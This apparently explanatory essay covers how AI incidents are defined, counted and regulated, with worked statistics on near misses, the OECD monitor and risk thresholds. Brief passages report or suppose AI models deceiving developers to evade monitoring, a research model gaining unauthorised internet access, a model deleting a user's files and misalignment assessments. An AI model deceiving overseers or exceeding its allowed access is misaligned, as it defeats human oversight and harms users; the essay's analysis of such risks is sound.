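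A good reason to exclude errors that a safeguard caught is that otherwise every fraudulent message a spam filter blocked would count as an incident. But if a clinic recorded only the ten cases, its records would not show that its software was still giving 200 wrong answers a year, or that patients depended on the clinicians' attention each time.

### What the laws require

Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system's malfunction, or another incident involving the system, counts as a "serious incident" if it results in one of four outcomes, whether directly or indirectly:

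- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act doesn't define "incident" on its own, and neither do the American laws below.

The European Commission's original proposal of 2021 covered incidents that "might have led or might lead" to the listed harms as well as those that did, so it would have included near misses. The final Act covers only incidents that lead to those harms. EU law on medical devices still has the wider wording. If the clinic's assistant counted as a medical device, a potentially fatal dose that a clinician caught could be a serious incident under the medical rules but not under the AI Act.

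The clause on fundamental rights is the only one of the four in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident that contains neither "serious" nor "death". An incident that breaks someone's finger is probably not serious under the Act, but an unlawfully discriminatory rejection of a job application could be, even if the applicant would not have got the job anyway. The OECD's otherwise similar definition requires a "serious" violation of rights. Whether the AI Act requires harm therefore depends partly on whether a breach of rights is itself a harm.

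The reporting deadline also depends on the type of harm. Under Article 73, providers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise. The article concerns high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendments postponed the rules for those systems to December 2027 at the earliest, so the deadlines will probably matter little before then. The Commission has published a separate reporting template for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

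California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses the term "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event. Sidhu and colleagues quote the clauses, which cover:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury (the weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it);
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
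- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.

The clause on deception does not require anyone to suffer harm, but it applies only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

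The final amended version of New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version defined safety incidents by reference to critical harm, meaning the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or a billion dollars in damage.

### Five events under the definitions

Suppose that five things happen:

1. A self-driving car kills a pedestrian.
2. A chatbot gives dangerous medical advice that nobody follows.
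3. Thieves use a stolen password to copy a model's weights, and nobody is injured.
4. A research model gains limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. This happened at OpenAI, which then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).
5. Testers find that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

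For the laws, the table shows only whether the event fits the definition, not whether the law covers that particular company or product.

| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD | AIAAIC | CSET | AI Act | California, New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal crash | Incident | Serious incident | Incident | Harm event | Serious incident | No |
| Advice nobody followed | Issue or product error | Hazard | Unclear | Harm issue | No | No |
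| Stolen weights | Probably outside | Incident or hazard | Incident, once public | Probably outside | Probably not | No |
| Internet access | Issue | Hazard | Unclear | Harm issue | No | Only if the model deceived its developer |
| Dangerous ability | Issue | Hazard | Probably not | Harm issue | No | No |

The crash is the only event that every organisation and the EU would place in its category for actual harm. The American laws leave it out because they cover frontier models, and a car's driving software is not one.

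The theft is the hardest case to classify. The AI Incident Database and CSET require the AI system's own behaviour to contribute to the harm, and the stolen model was only sitting on a server. Perset and colleagues, however, include attacks on AI systems among their examples of AI incidents, and Perset and Aranda count a company's financial losses as harm to property. The theft could therefore be an incident under the OECD's definition. If the loss didn't qualify, the theft would still be a hazard, since the thieves could misuse the model. California's law explicitly mentions the theft of weights, but only when it results in death or injury.

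The general description of the research model doesn't specify whether it deceived anyone, which could determine whether the case is an incident under the American laws. The clause on deception would not cover a model that found an unlocked connection, but it might cover one that hid its activity from its monitors, if this also showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Loss of control alone would not be enough, because that clause requires death or injury. It is also unclear whether the case meets AIAAIC's definition, because unexpected internet access, or the pause that followed it, may or may not amount to a disruption.

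A dangerous ability is a hazard under Guide 51 because it is a source of harm, and under the OECD's definition because it is a circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. If testers reported it to a list of OECD hazards, it would appear beside the chatbot's unused advice, which is an event that has already ended.

### Should companies have to report near misses?

Safety regulators collect reports of near misses because luck often decides whether an error injures anyone, as HSE's guidance explains. For AI, Hoffmann and Frase argue that records of actual harm show how well existing safeguards work and reveal unexpected harms, while records of potential harm let developers fix a weakness before it injures someone. Their example is "snow-blindness", the tendency of self-driving cars to detect lanes and obstacles less well in bad weather. Developers know about it from testing, and partly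 automated cars are already on the roads in winter. If developers reported it only after a crash, other manufacturers might learn of it too late.

Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. They also cite an argument from *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) that some harms appear insignificant individually but become severe in aggregate. A rule that covered only serious harm would miss such cases. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, propose a mandatory regime that covers every incident, regardless of severity, as well as near misses.

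The main objection to counting events without harm as incidents is the amount of work. If 1,000 clinics used the same dose assistant with the same results, a duty to report injuries would produce 5,000 reports a year, and a duty to report every wrong answer 200,000. Clinics would have to write these reports and the regulator would have to read them. The stricter tests for near misses would reduce the number to 10,000, but a clinician would then have to decide in each case what would have happened without luck.

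That decision also makes the legal duty to report less certain. A company that misses a deadline may face a penalty, so it needs to know in advance which events it must report. Participants in the OECD's workshops said that the causal chain behind an AI incident can be hard to prove, and asked for clear guidance on what "causes", "nearly causes" and "contributes to" mean. They also thought mandatory reporting could discourage companies from coming forward, and so might capture near misses less well than a voluntary system.

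Requiring harm makes the duty to report clearer when the harm is easy to observe, such as a broken arm. Hoffmann and Frase found that their annotators often disagreed about harms that nobody can observe directly. In one case, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed the game. Some people would call that an inconvenience, others emotional distress. When CSET's researchers applied their framework to the AI Incident Database, they stopped trying to separate actual from potential harm for discrimination, harmful content and rights violations. An early classification of 100 incidents in the database found 41 that caused harm, 15 near misses and 44 in which it was unclear or unknown whether harm had occurred.

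These objections count mainly against a legal duty to report near misses, and much less against recording them at all. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats how far a risk has materialised and how authorities enforce reporting as separate design choices. A regulator can therefore require reports of harm and invite reports of near misses. US aviation works roughly this way. According to McGregor and colleagues, operators must always report accidents, but reports of lesser incidents are voluntary unless an authority demands them. They add that a lower category, perhaps with a waiver of penalties, would encourage companies to disclose an event first and settle its classification later.

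California's clause on deception takes another approach by naming a particular harmless event that developers must report. The developer has to judge whether the model's behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk, rather than how close the model came to killing someone. This may be just as hard, but it applies to few events and few companies. Legislators could add other events in the same way, starting with the theft of weights whether or not anyone is injured, but they can name only the events they have thought of.

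### One incident or many?

People who agree on what counts as harm could still disagree about the number of incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, asking when an incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure is one incident or several, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people or deployments.

In 2018 journalists discovered that the Dutch tax authority's fraud detection system had wrongly accused thousands of families over childcare benefits. Hoffmann and Frase use the case as an example of several harms at once, because the system put families into debt and disproportionately accused immigrants. A database could count the case as one faulty system, two types of harm or thousands of accused families.

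The AI Incident Database classifies repeated failures as "variants", which are incidents that involve the same AI system as a known incident and have similar causes and harms. McGregor and colleagues introduced the category to save editors time. If the checkpoint system misidentified people every day, editors could attach each case to the first incident instead of writing a new entry. McGregor and colleagues expected the same problem with language models and image generators, which can produce thousands of similar failures. Each variant would have its own number under the original incident so that researchers could still cite it.

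Atherton and McGregor's current rules give editors some discretion. Editors can open a new incident if recording an event as a variant would obscure differences in the people, places or official responses involved. They can record a coordinated campaign as one incident and give an event within it a separate entry if that event is useful to find on its own. But they should not create an entry for every post or victim. In the clinic's case, they would probably record ten patients taking a wrong dose as one incident with nine variants, unless one of the patients died and an investigation followed.

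How a law counts incidents can decide whether anyone has to report at all. Suppose a chatbot gives the same bad advice to 100 people in different cities over a year, and all are seriously injured. If a rule covered only incidents with 100 or more victims, the developer would have to report these injuries if they counted as one incident, but not if they counted as 100. A threshold of one death or injury mostly avoids this problem, but a developer would still have to decide whether to file one report or 100. The OECD's phrase "series of events" allows for small incidents that add up to a serious one, but Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide when an incident is serious.

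## What do incident counts say about risk?

Reports to the AI Incident Database rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, as Booth (2026) wrote in TIME, and the first ten months of 2025 brought more incidents than all of 2024. These increases don't by themselves show that AI is becoming more dangerous at a similar rate, because the number of records also grows when more people use AI and when journalists write more about its failures.

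### How the OECD turns news into records

The largest of the public collections is the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which runs almost without human editors. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that software has repeated daily since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, a news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes the events tagged with AI concepts, such as machine learning or facial recognition. There are about 1,000 of these a day.
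2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm could plausibly occur) and unrelated events.
3. The models then sort each article separately, using its text. The most common label among the articles becomes the label of the event.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and details such as the type of harm. It works from three articles, which the software picks by how their outlets rank in their own countries.
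5. The software finds the ten existing records with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, it becomes a new record.

The third step can change a label. In the OECD's example, the models first classify an event as an incident, but then classify two of its three articles as hazards, so the event becomes a hazard. Suppose the clinic's dose assistant injures a patient, and one newspaper describes the injury while two others mostly discuss what such errors could do to other patients. The monitor might then file the case as a hazard even though somebody was hurt. The label depends on what most of the articles emphasise and on how the models classify them.

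The number of records also depends on when articles appear. Event Registry adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to show up as a separate event. A lawsuit a year after an injury could therefore create a second record of the same injury, unless the fifth step catches the duplicate.

The OECD's live monitor, *AIM*, listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards on 1 December 2026. Two records from that day appear to describe the same breach of Canadian government networks. One covers only the breach, while the other combines it with a British test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated company network. The monitor's explanation for the second record counts the simulated break-in as harm that had already happened.

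Of 17 records with that date, six are hazards, and none of the six was a near miss. One is a warning that advanced AI could wipe up to $500 trillion off the value of the world's assets. Three more are warnings from Denmark's central bank, Britain's bank regulator and the Bangladesh Army. The other two are a stress test by the credit rating agency Fitch and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit.

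The incidents vary as much in size. In November, the OECD's *AIM* counted as one incident a survey which found that employers had asked 19.1 per cent of US workers replaced by AI to come back. It also counted as one incident the case of a law professor whose lecture notes Anthropic's Claude deleted by accident, although the files were recoverable.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor earlier in the year, so more than a third of the monitor's records described no actual harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found fewer incidents after cleaning the data. It checked the monitor's reports up to September for actual harm, grouped those about the same episode and merged those that other databases already had. This left 6,129 incidents that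 only the monitor had recorded.

### Trends in the share of news

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes take up a growing share of the coverage, some take up a shrinking share, and others come and go.

A shrinking share doesn't mean fewer incidents. If a theme goes from 30 reports out of 100 to 45 out of 300, its share halves from 30 to 15 per cent while the number of reports rises by half. The paper therefore shows which dangers the media write about more than before, relative to the others, but not which dangers have grown.

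The monitor's live page also reports that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news, although they get more attention than they used to. Using a share corrects for the growth of AI coverage in general, but it doesn't show how common incidents are relative to how much AI is used. If newspapers wrote three times as many stories about AI stock prices and product launches, the share would fall without anybody being safer.

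Comparing incident counts over time can also mislead. Before November 2024 the OECD used older machine-learning methods to find incidents, and it has been relabelling the earlier records with the newer methods. Any chart that mixes results from both could show a jump or drop caused only by the change in methods.

### Three reasons for a rising count

Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count combines how much people use AI, how often each use does harm, and how likely it is that anyone reports the harm. As a formula:

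recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × share reported

Suppose a public database picks up 20 per cent of the injuries that the dose assistant causes. In the first year clinicians ask 200,000 questions and one question in 40,000 leads to an injury:

200,000 × 1/40,000 × 20% = 1 record

A few years later, clinicians ask 800,000 questions. The developer has improved the assistant, so only one question in 80,000 leads to an injury. A court case has also made journalists more alert, and the database now picks up 40 per cent:

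800,000 × 1/80,000 × 40% = 4 records

The number of records has quadrupled, from one to four, and the number of injured patients has doubled, from five to ten, but the risk per question has halved. A hospital choosing an assistant mainly needs to know the risk per question, while a health ministry also needs to know how many patients were injured. Neither figure can be worked out from the records, because quite different numbers of questions and injuries could have led to the same four records.

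| Year | Uses | Injuries per use | Share reported | Injuries | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 20% | 5 | 1 |
| Later, with wider use of a safer assistant | 800,000 | 1 in 80,000 | 40% | 10 | 4 |
| Later, with a more dangerous assistant | 200,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 20 | 4 |
| Later, with more press attention only | 200,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 80% | 5 | 4 |

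For the OECD's monitor, the formula needs a fourth factor, the number of records per incident. If each injury produced two records on average, every figure in the last column would double.

The share reported is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six stages. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and report it. A database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition. If 70 per cent of cases pass each stage, about 12 per cent reach the database. Raising the pass rate to 80 per cent at every stage would bring that share to about 26 per cent, more than doubling the number of records even if AI did as much harm as before.

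Some kinds of harm are also much more likely than others to be recorded. A fatal crash of a driverless car, or a chatbot's shocking answer to an American user, will probably end up in a database. Mengesha and colleagues contrast these with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a country where few people speak English. That harm may go unrecorded because nobody there has the money to sue and no journalist writes about it. The editors of the AI Incident Database (2026) likewise say they capture only a fraction of incidents, and point to the importance of reports in languages other than English. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents in which they were involved.

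### An estimate for chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for conversations in which American users bring up suicide or self-harm with a chatbot. They asked how often the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. Their figures show that the answer depends heavily on what one counts.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
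| Matching records in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Bad responses per conversation on the subject | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The monitor's records suggest that the problem grew almost tenfold, but according to the estimates, the number of bad responses grew by two thirds and the chance of getting one fell by nearly half.

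The estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and from its figures on how often its models responded well. They assumed that users of other chatbots behave the same way and that those chatbots respond as ChatGPT does. After allowing for such errors, they estimated only a 59 per cent probability that use rose while the rate of bad responses fell.

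They call a bad response a "harm", but in Guide 51's terms it is a hazardous event, because many of the users will not have hurt themselves. The last row of the table therefore gives the frequency of hazardous events. Estimating the risk of injury would also require knowing how often a bad response contributes to one, which the data don't show.

### Crashes per mile

Driverless cars are one of the few uses of AI with a usable denominator. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, including those that deploy an airbag, put someone in hospital or cause specified damage to property. Because reporting is mandatory, companies probably report a high and fairly steady share of these crashes. Mengesha and colleagues found that the count nearly doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025.

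They estimate that the cars' total mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million over the same period, so the crash rate fell from about 9.4 to about 5.4 per million miles.

The crash counts are fairly reliable, although several companies may report the same crash. The mileage for 2025 is less reliable. Mengesha and colleagues took the total announced by Waymo, the largest operator, and scaled it up to the whole industry. They had two estimates of Waymo's share, 49 per cent based on miles and 68 per cent based on crash reports, and used the average. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles using 49 per cent and about 7.5 using 68 per cent. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the conclusion that the rate fell does not depend on this choice.

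A falling rate could have several causes, however, such as better software or more driving on roads where crashes are rarer. The comparison also covers only driverless cars in two successive years. Judging whether they are safer than human drivers would require the crash rate of human drivers on similar roads, with the same kinds of crash included. The kinds of crash need to match because most of the reported crashes damaged property and injured nobody, and human drivers don't always report minor crashes. Mengesha and colleagues note that a full analysis would also subtract the harm that driverless cars prevent by replacing other cars.

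### What near misses can add

Serious injuries are often too rare to show whether a system is getting safer. The clinic expects five injuries a year, but by chance it could easily have two in one year and nine in another. It also expects 200 wrong answers a year, a number that would usually vary by chance between about 170 and 230. If the developer halved the error rate, the clinic might see two or three injuries the next year, which could be luck. It would also see about 100 wrong answers, and that drop would be too large to be luck.

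This is the main statistical argument for recording near misses. Some safety managers have gone further and used the number of minor events to predict serious ones. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and estimated in 1931 that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. If these ratios were fixed, a company could prevent deaths by preventing enough small mishaps.

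Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele object that minor and severe accidents often have different causes, so reducing one kind need not reduce the other. The number of slips on a wet floor is little help in estimating the chance of an explosion. Another difficulty is that the clinic's ratio of near misses to injuries depends on how well the clinicians check the answers.

| Wrong answers that clinicians catch | Near misses | Injuries | Near misses per injury |
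|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 199 | 1 | 199 |
| 95% | 195 | 5 | 39 |
| 80% | 180 | 20 | 9 |

When the checking gets worse, near misses fall from 195 to 180 and injuries rise from 5 to 20. A manager who watched only the near misses would think the clinic had become slightly safer. To notice that the checking had worsened, the manager would also need to know how many wrong answers the clinicians missed.

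The OECD's count of hazards is an even weaker sign of danger, because an increase may only mean that more central banks have published reports about AI.

### Sorting incidents by type of risk

Several researchers have compared what people worry about with what databases record. One tool for this is the AI Incident Tracker, which applies the MIT repository's causal and domain taxonomies to the AI Incident Database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how a language model first summarises and categorises each incident. In a separate step, the model rates the severity of the harm using only the structured information, because commentary in the original news reports had contributed to errors.

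Mylius added ten categories of harm, such as physical harm, financial loss and damage to property, because the MIT domains focus on types of risk and do not cover some of these harms. In spot checks, the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20 per cent of incidents, and in some cases by more. Mylius therefore describes the trends as only illustrative.

Errors of this size matter most for the rarest and worst incidents. Suppose 20 of 1,000 incidents belong in the top severity grade. If the tool wrongly put 2 per cent of the other 980 in that grade, it would add about 20 more, and about half of the incidents in the top grade would be misclassified.

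*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares 37,401 mentions of risks in model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, with the MIT repository and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The cards came from a collection of about 460,000 on the website Hugging Face, of which only 64,116 had a section on risks. Most of those sections were copies or unfilled templates.

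Developers wrote mainly about discrimination and toxic content (44 per cent of mentions) and technical failures (37 per cent). These two domains made up 27 and 24 per cent of incidents. The other five domains look like this:

| MIT domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
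| Overreliance and loss of agency | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups of experts have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation. The evidence is strong for developers on malicious use, which makes up less than a fifth as large a share of their risks as it does of incidents. The evidence is weaker for researchers, because GPT-4o sorted the incidents while people sorted the researchers' risks. When Rao and colleagues tested the model on the researchers' risks, it matched the human coders 83 per cent of the time, and many of the mismatches were entries it had moved to malicious use or misinformation. Some of the gap between researchers' risks and incidents could therefore come from the difference in sorting.

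Rao and colleagues also interpret the data unevenly. Socioeconomic harm makes up a much larger share of the research than of the incident records, which they regard as foresight by researchers because slow harms rarely make the news. But the same selective reporting could explain why fraud is so common in the records. The MIT repository's shares come from counting headings in documents and the database's from counting newsworthy events, so neither measures how often a harm occurs.

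Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) sorted 499 incidents by hand in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They separately recorded the harm, who suffered it and the failures that led to it, which avoids many of the problems of a list that mixes them. When a lawyer submitted court cases that a model had invented, for instance, they recorded both the model's hallucination and the lawyer's failure to check. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents and hallucination to 56. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subjects of fake pornographic images.

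Li and colleagues contrast this with an analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, in which the vast majority harmed the person using the system. They attribute the difference to generative AI. That is plausible for fake images and voices, but the teams' methods also differed, since the earlier team used language models to classify the incidents.

When a report didn't make clear whether anyone had suffered, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case and recorded harm. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, and the researchers coded it as if the decision had been wrong. Their figures are therefore partly about what could have happened, and they warn that the incidents probably don't represent how often each harm occurs.

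Allmendinger and colleagues asked whether companies had warned of the kinds of harm that later occurred. US-listed companies must disclose risks that matter to investors, so they compared 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved, using the MIT subdomains. In half of the cases, the company did not mention that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. The filings covered 67 per cent of system failures, but only 2 per cent of harms such as damage to public information or democratic processes.

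Two cases from November 2024 involve Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its filings covered the type of risk that occurred when the Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not what happened when changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent. In the search case, as with the retailer's rejected applicants, the losses fell on people outside the company.

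The share of missing risk types falls from 50 to 42 per cent when they are matched using the seven broader MIT domains instead of the 24 subdomains. In 26 per cent of cases, the company had not disclosed any AI harm in its filings.

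## Is a dangerous capability a hazard or a risk?

Incident records help little with disasters that haven't happened yet, such as an epidemic started with help from an AI model. Developers therefore test what a model can do before they release it, and many of their safety policies depend on the results. The MIT team classifies dangerous capabilities as risks, while Uuk and colleagues classify them as sources of risk.

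Guide 51 supports Uuk and colleagues, since a model that can help someone build a weapon is a potential source of harm, and therefore a hazard, as soon as its training ends. Testers check whether the model can help with a dangerous task under at least some prompts. Like IARC's evaluations of carcinogens, these tests don't estimate how many people will be exposed to the danger.

"Hazard" may sound too negative for an ability that also does good. A model that helps a criminal find security holes in a hospital's network can also help the hospital repair them first. "Risk source" avoids this problem because ISO 31000 defines risk to include gains as well as losses.

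### What has to happen before anyone is harmed

Suppose a model can find security holes in company software. For this to cause harm, a criminal has to want to use the model and get access to it, the model has to help instead of refusing, and the attack has to get past the target's defences. The damage could be an afternoon without email or a month without production. These factors correspond to Guide 51's elements of risk, and a test of the model's skill covers only a small part of them, namely how likely an attack is to work once the model has helped.

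An AI system acting on its own can cause harm without a criminal's involvement, but it needs both a tendency to act against its developer's wishes and the means to do so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models up to July 2026, addresses these factors separately. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment (aims that conflict with what the developer intended) is very unlikely to pervade a model without Anthropic knowing. If it did, the report claims, safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. A reader can doubt one of these claims without rejecting the others.

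### Systemic risk in European law

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. High-impact capabilities are abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or actual or foreseeable damage to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

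The Act therefore defines this kind of risk partly by its source. It also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic), so a model can receive the label "with systemic risk" before anyone has estimated a probability. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung call such a figure a compute threshold in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They consider computing power a very imperfect proxy for risk, suitable only as a first filter for models that need a closer look.

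The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI separates risks from their sources more carefully. Developers can use this voluntary document, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. According to the law firm BCLP, an appendix covers the types, nature and sources of systemic risks. CSET reports that developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks and examine sources of risk other than the model's capabilities.

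| Source of systemic risk | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the model can do | Finding security holes |
| Propensity | What the model tends to do | Making up facts |
| Affordance | What its surroundings allow it to do | Using the internet without supervision |

This division is clearer than the two tables of Uuk and colleagues, which list some sources again as risks. The Code is less strict about the division when developers decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must define tiers for each risk by the model's capabilities, and may add propensities or risk estimates. A developer could therefore correctly list cyber offence as a risk and then measure only how good its model is at hacking.

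### Two kinds of threshold

Capability thresholds are also the most common kind in companies' own safety policies, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer names a dangerous ability in advance and commits to stronger safeguards if a model gains it, such as better protection against theft or filters that block certain answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon. Anthropic has separate thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research, and revised both between its first risk report of 2026 and its second, in August.

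A risk threshold instead limits the probability and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues give examples from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For AI, a company might commit to not letting its model raise the likelihood of a given amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points.

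In 2024, Koessler and colleagues considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but risk estimates too unreliable to depend on. They recommended that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They also allowed risk thresholds to express severity as an event, such as the acquisition of a biological weapon. This removes the need to estimate the number of deaths, but the result is the probability of a hazardous event, which is not yet a risk in Guide 51's sense.

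The Frontier Model Forum says the named abilities would be intolerable "in the absence of sufficient" safeguards. A capability threshold therefore includes an assumption about the rest of the sequence, and checking that assumption requires some estimate of the missing numbers.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

The nuclear and aerospace industries developed probabilistic risk assessment in the middle of the twentieth century to make such estimates. Engineers break an accident into steps, estimate how likely each step is, and combine the results. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a version for AI systems, which works roughly as follows:

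1. Assessors list the features of the system that could be sources of harm, including its abilities, its knowledge and its affordances.
2. They trace the paths from each feature to damage in the outside world. They also work backwards from the damage to whatever could make it possible.
3. They estimate a band of likelihood and a band of severity for each path, and write down their evidence and assumptions.
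4. They combine the estimates for all the paths in a summary.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) similarly distinguishes between building scenarios that lead from hazards to harms and estimating how likely and severe each scenario is. It describes one arrangement in which developers would repeat both steps and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance.

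An invented example shows the arithmetic. A model can help unskilled criminals shut down a company's network for a week, which they could not do without it. Each year 500 groups ask for this help. The developer's filter blocks 80 per cent of them, and 1 in 20 of the others succeeds:

500 × 20% × 1/20 = 5 shutdowns a year

Working backwards from the shutdown might reveal another path to it. If a company lets the model manage its network, the model could shut the network down by mistake, and a filter meant to block criminals would not prevent that.

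Suppose a regulator allows two shutdowns a year. This is a risk threshold, and the developer can convert it into a capability threshold by working out how useful the model can be to a criminal before shutdowns reach that limit.

| Requests the filter blocks | Groups that get help | Shutdowns if 1 in 20 succeeds | Highest success rate that meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 25 | 1 in 250 |
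| 80% | 100 | 5 | 1 in 50 |
| 99% | 5 | 0.25 | 2 in 5 |

The ability in the third column is the same in all three rows, but the number of shutdowns varies by a factor of 100. The last column varies by the same factor, so a capability threshold is only as reliable as the estimates of safeguards and exposure it is based on. If a stronger model also attracted more criminals, the developer would have to recalculate the whole table.

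The result also depends on inputs that may be unknown. If assessors can only say that between 1 in 100 and 1 in 5 of the groups with help will succeed, the middle row gives one to 20 shutdowns a year, so they can't tell whether the model meets the limit of two. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, raises a more basic difficulty. The classical method assumes that engineers can identify most kinds of failure in advance, but language models work in open-ended settings, can fail in ways that hide their errors, and make decisions that are hard to trace.

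### What the evidence says about the step from ability to harm

Researchers can measure some of these inputs by experiment. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with practical laboratory work. The leading models had already outperformed experts in written tests on laboratory procedures, but such tests don't measure practical skills such as handling a pipette or noticing that a culture has died.

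Hong and colleagues randomly divided 153 novices into a group with access to mid-2025 AI models and a group with only the internet. About 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed a core set of tasks, against 6.6 per cent of the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but again not significantly. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

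The trial is good evidence that a high score in a written test doesn't translate directly into laboratory skill. It is weaker evidence that the models gave no help, since so few people finished that a real difference would have been hard to detect. It also covered one step of a long sequence, with models that are now more than a year old. In the shutdown example, the trial would correspond to measuring the success rate of the groups that get help, but not how many groups there are.

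A review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how models' capabilities can affect a judgement about risk. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had seen only the internal version of that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

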